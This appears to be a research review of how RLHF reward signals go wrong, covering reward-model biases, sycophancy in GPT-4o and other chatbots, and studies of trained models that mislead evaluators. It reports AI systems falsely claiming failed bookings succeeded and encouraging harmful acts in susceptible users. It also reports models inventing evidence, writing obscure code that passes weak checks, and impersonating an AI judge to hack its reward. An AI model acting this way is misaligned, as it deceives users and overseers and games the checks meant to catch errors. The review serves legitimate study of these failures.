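Across 20 topics, the search on Skywork-Llama-8B produced 17 candidates, 10 of which replicated on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for triple spaces between words when users asked for the assistant's opinion on politics. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led to spelling mistakes as the first candidate, which the reward model scored lower. Later rounds tested repeated words and then extra spacing, which it scored higher. The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time in that round.

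Raters seem unlikely to have caused the reward model's preference for triple spaces, but they could more easily have caused its preference for invented details. When users asked about events that had never happened, the reward model scored answers containing such details higher. The AI judge, which recognised the inventions, preferred those answers only 16% of the time. Raters who didn't check the details might have liked them too, but an experiment with this judge can't show what ordinary raters would have done.

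In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or fragment of a word, and each model has between 128,000 and 256,000 of them.

They repeated the exercise with "best" and "worst". Scores were more sensitive to differences among positive words when the question asked for the best thing, and on average more sensitive to differences among negative words when it asked for the worst. The researchers compare this to a human framing effect, in which people choosing which of two holidays to take attend to the attractions, while people choosing which to cancel attend to the drawbacks. But this pattern isn't clearly a mistake in a reward model, because someone naming the worst thing ever has good reason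 to distinguish carefully among bad things.

The models' preference for common words is harder to defend. More frequent words scored higher in all ten models for "best" and in seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the team adjusted for how positive each word was. The effect then remained in only two models for "best", but in eight for "worst". A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which has learned which words are common. Christian and colleagues suspect that some of this learning affects the scores. If so, pretraining can bias the reward model as well as the base policy, whatever the raters do.

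They also compared the scores with rankings from a website where 12,515 visitors had voted on pairs of people, things and ideas. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers attribute this to words for minority groups appearing disproportionately in answers that raters rejected as harmful. If so, reward models learned to penalise the words as well as the abuse, much as others learned to reward jargon along with knowledge. The low scores are clear, but the comparison is only suggestive about their cause, because the website's visitors weren't the raters and one-word answers are unlike most of what reward models train on.

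### A few hundred biased pairs

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traced formatting preferences from people through reward models to trained assistants. In the Chatbot Arena data, 38.8% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 31.7% of losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones. These comparisons don't control for content, but they are consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people favour lists when the content is almost the same.

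For the controlled part of the study, the researchers started with comparisons that GPT-4 had labelled. They deleted every answer containing the format in question, then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had it. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the format.

| Biased pairs added | Reward model prefers bold text | Reward model prefers lists |
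|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few could have a large effect because the deletions had left the format only in winning answers. Ordinary ratings would include both winning and losing lists, which should make a reward model harder to sway, but the experiment shows how little data it takes to sway one when a format is rare.

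The bias then spread to the assistants. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on pairs that the reward models had labelled. The model already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model that had seen no biased pairs. Adding pairs that favoured bold text to the reward model's training data led to more bold text. In a second experiment, they started with a model that used less formatting and compared training on a fixed set of answers with training in which the reward model kept scoring the assistant's latest answers. Formatting increased more in the second case, because the assistant could keep producing whatever scored well and being rewarded for it.

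Formatting is the only bias here with evidence at every stage, but the evidence doesn't follow the same preferences throughout. The assistants were trained on artificial, entirely one-sided pairs rather than on the voters' mild preferences.

Deleting the biased examples worked poorly. Lists are so common that this removed 57% of the comparisons, and the reward model trained on the rest was worse at judging other things. A better remedy was to train the reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, with a penalty whenever the quality score varied with the formatting. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little or no loss of accuracy.

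### Familiar text and narrower writing

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar, easy-to-process text.

They measured how typical a text is by how probable a base model finds it. From HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, they took 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. The more probable answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They then described the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

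$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \rho(y \mid x)$$

Here $\rho$ is again the base policy and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the earlier formula for the best-scoring assistant gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the cost of drift. If there is no typicality bias, the exponent is 1, and jokes of equal quality keep the proportions they had in the base policy. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. The exponent is then 2, so a joke that was ten times as common as another becomes a hundred times as common, even though raters think the two are equally funny. A lower drift cost increases the exponent further.

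The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates can't simply be put into the formula, where a $\beta$ of 0.1 would then give a very large exponent. They use average probability per token and a helpfulness rating, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and a reward model's score. Some of the measured bias could also be good judgement, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may well be more probable.

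The remedy doesn't require any training. The user asks for five jokes along with their probabilities, instead of one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this made creative writing output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, so the trained models evidently could still produce varied output. This doesn't prove that raters' tastes had suppressed the variety, since the same prompt might help whatever the cause.

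Narrow output in assistants has other possible causes besides typicality bias in raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Training after the base stage also doesn't always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data. There is evidence of typicality bias in raters and of narrow output in assistants, but the link between them is a derivation. None of these studies tested it by training two assistants on ratings that differed only in typicality bias.

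### Removing one bias and getting another

Fein and colleagues also tried to repair their reward models without retraining them. To find the length bias, they recorded a model's internal activity on padded and unpadded solutions and took the difference between the two averages. This gives a direction $p$ in the model's activity that roughly stands for length. They then removed that component from the activity $h$ before the model computed its score:

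$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct solutions rose from 56% to 76%. The DeBERTa model's accuracy returned to chance, which is the correct result because its apparent skill had come from length. The same method reduced the average penalty for hedging from 23 points to about zero, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed.

The method failed on agreement. On maths questions, removing the agreement direction from AllenAI-Llama-8B increased how often it agreed with wrong users from 76% to 89%. It also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion when its own answer was wrong, from 96% to 28%. Papadatos and Freedman's similar probe did reduce flattery in comments on poems. The results may differ because a user's answer to a maths question is evidence about the right answer, so a reward model loses useful information if it ignores it.

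Even a fix that works on the reward model may create new problems when an assistant is trained against it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting points for every token in an answer. Average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Hedges add words, and the reward model already gave lower scores to answers that contained them, so dropping them was an easy way to shorten answers. The loss of accuracy may have a separate cause, since a shorter answer also leaves the assistant less room to work through the question.

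Length is also tied to sycophancy. The team examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users thought the poster was in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so penalising length could favour them. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably catch this kind of substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, repair and test answers, but different base policies. All four produce identical test scores, even when the tester knows the true quality of each answer. Yet after training, one assistant has improved, one has improved but gained a new bias, one has swapped the old bias for another, and one is worse because the repair went too far. To tell them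 apart, a developer has to optimise against the repaired reward model, then measure the quality of the resulting answers and several biases in them. The team surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported all of this.

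## Training on users' approval: GPT-4o in 2025 and the Science experiments of 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered people too much. By OpenAI's account, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had been trained partly on ratings from ChatGPT users and had done well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI explained what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the withdrawal, and at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

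### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI builds a ChatGPT update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them in one model. The last stage is reinforcement learning with several rewards. Some depend on whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others on whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each reward counts.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory (information carried over from earlier conversations). OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

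Adding a new reward can do this even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 0.4 points ahead. The candid answer still leads by 0.05 points if the ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, but the flattering one leads by 0.1 if they make up half. If an assistant flatters 30% of the time before training and the drift cost is 0.1, the earlier formula for the best-scoring assistant gives 21% flattery in the first case and 54% in the second. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

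Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that hired raters make. The person giving the rating asked the question, so they often have a stake in the answer. They usually see only one answer, so they can't tell when a blunter one would have served them better.

### What the tests showed before release

The results generally looked good both in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new model. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because the users had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

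The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage to measure users' approval of a model that OpenAI had partly trained to win their approval. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this kind of test in 2019. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve launches, including the offline ones, tracked sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and Anthropic had published tests for it in 2023.

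OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had been misleading in the small trial, but it was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend, so it still had some use as a warning.

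Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and the like as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let volunteers try some models early. In its first post, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

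It's hard to tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. Neither post reports retraining the model with only that reward removed and the rest of the update unchanged, and the rollback reversed every change at once. OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight, since the company could inspect the rewards and had no obvious reason to blame a signal it found useful. But it is still an early assessment by the company that made the mistake. The evidence about detection is firmer, and it shows that OpenAI released the model because users approved of it.

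### Simulated users who reward bad answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown in a controlled experiment how badly this kind of training could go. The team trained a small Llama 3 model that Meta had tuned to be safe, using other language models to play the users and rate its answers. Each round made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the team then collected ratings of the new model's answers and trained again.

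In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated encouragement highly. Despite its safety training, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

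The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having most users rate harmful encouragement poorly. Only 2% still rewarded it, and their background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users and gave the others sensible advice. The majority's low ratings didn't prevent this because the model could use the notes to tell the two groups apart and earn the highest reward by treating them differently. The same result would follow from Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which applies to each prompt separately. Hired raters are harder to exploit in this way, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

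Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores on Anthropic's sycophancy tests and on a test for toxic language often didn't change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead deceptively steered users away from booking more often.

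When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This suggests that a developer couldn't rely on the written reasoning to expose the problem. The justifications aren't strong evidence of an intention to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The main weakness of the experiment is that Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. We therefore can't infer from the results how many real people would do so, and the team calls one of the four settings unrealistic. The models were also small, although Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. The experiment does show that if a few users reward harmful answers, and the model can recognise those users, training can teach it to give them such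 answers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) later tested a reward model that predicts how often real users will give a chatbot's answer a "Love Reaction". Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. Ten updates is a small sample, but the model seems to have learned very well what these users liked. The paper still recommends using it only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone.

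### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how flattery affects people who receive it when asking for personal advice. OpenAI's posts don't measure this. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming a person's actions or self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with what the person literally said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" both contradicts and flatters them.

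The researchers first tested eleven models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work dates the tests to between March and August 2025 and lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a version of GPT-4o from before the April update among the models. Any sycophancy they found in GPT-4o therefore didn't come from that update.

The main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the paper's chart shows each model's difference from that figure. The average difference was 48, which would put the models at about 87%.

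These percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. For the typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies. The rest gave advice without an explicit verdict, or were neutral or irrelevant. When the researchers counted explicit approval as a share of all replies, most of the models still approved more often than people did, but two of the smaller ones approved less often.

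They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

The human figure for these posts is 0% because the researchers picked only posts where the verdict went against the poster. An individual reader would sometimes disagree with the crowd, so 51 points overstates the difference between a chatbot and one human adviser. Still, 51% is a high rate of disagreement with a clear verdict. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, and the models approved in 47% of the replies that took a side.

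### What affirmation did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Readers had blamed the poster in all four, but GPT-4o hadn't. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum's readers. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI.

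In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. The affirming version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did when given the same conversations.

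The table shows how much the affirming reply changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the disapproving one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Imagined conflict, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varying source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
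| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had a view of what had happened. Willingness to repair meant being willing to apologise, do something to improve matters and change one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the affirming one.

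Participants also had more trust in the affirming model's competence and honesty. A warmer tone didn't change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't make it less persuasive. In the preprint's analysis of written comments, 7% of participants who had received affirmation called the AI objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had received disapproval. The affirming chatbot rarely asked participants to consider how the other person might see things, and few of them would have noticed the omission.

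### A high rating for advice that may not help

These experiments are the clearest evidence so far that a person's stated preference can go against their own interests. Most tests of rater bias compare a rating with a fact, such as whether a summary contains an error, but these experiments had no such fact for people to get wrong. People gave a higher rating to the reply that left them less willing to mend a relationship. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the reply itself must have caused the difference. A developer who had only the ratings would conclude that the affirming chatbot gave better advice.

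The argument assumes that people are better off if they try to repair the relationship, which is often but not always true. Someone whose friend has treated them badly may be right to think the friend is at fault, and a chatbot that agrees isn't making a mistake. In the live chat, the researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody had established who was at fault. In the other two experiments, readers had blamed the poster, but participants were only imagining the situation. The best evidence that affirmation was wrong therefore comes from different experiments than the best evidence about people's real lives. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask participants weeks later which reply they wished they had received, which would have been a closer measure of their considered preference.

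The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so some of the difference in ratings could reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemns people more than a liking for one that flatters them. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but the gap between them gives some idea of what such training might do. In the live chat, the affirming chatbot's quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the disapproving one's. Judging by the confidence interval, ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If they were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than one of the disapproving chatbot about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60–40 split in the earlier worked example, where a pressure of 5 raised agreement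 from 30% to 76%. A real assistant would have more than these two options, and a kind but honest reply might earn higher ratings than either.

The results also complicate OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Participants said they were more likely to return to the affirming chatbot. If a company measures satisfaction partly by whether people keep using its product, it may still reward the chatbot for affirming users, as it did when it relied on short-term feedback.

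### People may not want still more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reported more reassuring results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either alone or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

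The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and on average 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. But talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings, so the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it also made people's answers slightly more accurate. The likely reason is that even a one-sided adviser mentions some things the user hadn't thought of. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

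The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on choices compared with no chat. People also liked it slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always reward more flattery.

The two studies can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with more of it. People may prefer a moderately flattering assistant to either a harsh or a fawning one. If so, training on their ratings would push an assistant towards that middle level and no further, though the level people like best could still be higher than is good for them. The subject probably matters too.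 Learning that you have misjudged a savings plan is less painful than learning that you have wronged a friend, and Conlon and Schwardmann expect sycophancy to do more harm where people's self-image is at stake.

### Sycophancy in leading models in late 2026

Leading models were still sycophantic in 2026, but the evidence conflicts on whether they are becoming more so. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant. Their paper dates from May 2026, so the comparison excludes later models.

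Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 news report in Russian, describes a Stanford study that tracked weaknesses earlier papers had found in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

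*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found a low average level of sycophancy across 8,830 scored responses. Responses that scored worse for sycophancy also tended to score worse for truthfulness, but one AI judge gave both scores at the same time, so a poor impression of a response could have affected both. When the *Science* paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI didn't comment on it directly but pointed to their recent efforts to reduce sycophancy, according to *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, an Associated Press story on ScienceAlert.

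Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a November study of how sycophancy develops during training, separately measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it shares the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the third, because it can learn to defend a fact without learning to tell users they behaved badly.

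*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models' measured sycophancy changes substantially when users phrase the same thing as a question rather than an assertion. Like Batzner and colleagues, it raises the concern that researchers rarely check sycophancy scores against people's own judgement. Cheng and colleagues, and Conlon and Schwardmann, did compare their AI judges with human judges and found good agreement, at least on whether a reply clearly took the user's side.

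## When raters cannot check the answer: an experiment on persuasive errors

Raters may reward flattery because they enjoy it, but even raters who want only the correct answer can train an assistant badly if they can't tell which answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. After RLHF, the models were little or no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers. Critics later found that the models had lacked much of the information they needed during training, which limits what we can conclude about ordinary RLHF.

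### Two tasks with known answers

The first task used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Both the answers and the programs can be checked independently. Several people working without a time limit had established the right answers for QuALITY, and APPS problems come with an average of 34 unit tests each, which run the program and check its output.

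The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they first studied how people check code. Their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest APPS tests. This rule matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

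For the final evaluation, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A practice round had removed people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Readers earned \$3 for a correct verdict and \$1.50 for a wrong one. Students earned \$9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and \$1 for a wrong one. None of the raters knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

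### More approval for wrong answers

In the table, an evaluator makes an error by accepting a wrong answer or failing to accept a right one. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
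| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract says the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, using the task-specific reward, and by 18.3% on APPS. These figures are percentage points, and in relative terms evaluators accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

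With the Chatbot Arena reward, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.4 points while the share of correct answers fell by 1.8. The evaluators' error rate rose by 7.4 points, and together these figures reveal where the extra approval went. Let $W$ be the change in the share of answers that were wrong and approved, and $R$ the change in the share that were right and approved. Then

$$W + R = 9.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W + (-1.8 - R) = 7.4$$

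where the bracket is the change in right answers that evaluators failed to approve. The solution is $W = 9.3$ and $R = 0.1$, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse after training than if they had tossed a coin.

The evaluators still made an effort when judging the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every version of the experiment, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

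The researchers also trained models with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### How the answers changed

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. It might argue for one option and then switch to the other, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it still invented evidence, but more convincingly, and its arguments were more consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

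The coding model's wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Evaluators therefore relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

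A reward for passing two easy tests favours programs that pass easy tests, whatever else is wrong with them, so misleading programs need not reflect any intent to mislead. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their own model's programs.

### Why this differs from flattery

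In the experiments on personal advice, people gave higher ratings to a reply that may have been worse for them. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, by contrast, had no personal stake in the passages and earned more by being right. Their stated and considered preferences both seem to have been for the truth, but they could only reward what looked true in the time they had. Asking them to value accuracy over tone wouldn't have helped much, because they were already trying to. A test for sycophancy could also miss the problem, since the wrong answers didn't depend on what the evaluator believed.

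Unsure evaluators may be especially easy to mislead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders arguing for the truth had an advantage of only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the measure, with people who were 50% confident in their first answer. The advantage was 14 to 17 points with people who were 90% confident. A rater who can't check an answer is likely to be closer to the less confident group.

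The result also counts as amplification, with the raters' own accuracy as the baseline. In the earlier worked examples, raters always favoured agreement 60–40, and training exaggerated that fixed preference. Here the raters' error rate increased because training had made the model's mistakes harder for them to catch, even though their reading and programming skills had not declined.

This could make collecting fresh ratings during training less useful, because in this experiment the new ratings would have contained more errors than the old ones.

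### What the models couldn't see

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the trained reading model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

The code showed a likely reason. During training, the reading model was given only about the first tenth of a typical passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. (An appendix to the original paper lists their inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.) The reading model usually couldn't work out the right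 answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so sounding convincing was almost the only way to get a higher score.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the assistant reason before answering. The assistant's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the assistant learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the original decline depended on more than the missing text.

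According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as part of the design, because real raters can't check long documents in the time they have. This argument is partly convincing, but a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. The reading experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a reward can't detect falsehood, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

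Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so their critique leaves a gap too. Their corrected model made fewer errors, but people might still have found the remaining ones more persuasive than before.

The programming result is less vulnerable to these objections. Training cut off about 35% of the prompts, and a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged dense code. But most prompts were complete, and the reward had much the same flaws as the evaluators' own checking.

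### Time limits and production training

The evaluators had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. With an hour, they would presumably have caught many more errors. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so we don't know how much either would help. They point out that companies also use ratings from anonymous, untrained people who may spend only a minute on each. Hired experts with proper tools should do better, at least until the work becomes too hard for them as well.

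Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers use hired raters. Their doubt seems right, because the percentages come from small models in an unusual setup and aren't sound estimates for a commercial assistant.

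### Later experiments with AI judges

A Google DeepMind experiment avoids the problem of missing information, though it uses an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging its solutions. The judge saw each problem in full and could solve about two-thirds of them itself. As training continued, the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The trained model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell.

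The assistant had learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained these fake comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Human raters might not be fooled in the same way, because they would probably notice a fake verdict in the middle of a solution. But the experiment shows that training can reduce a judge's accuracy even when the judge has the information it needs.

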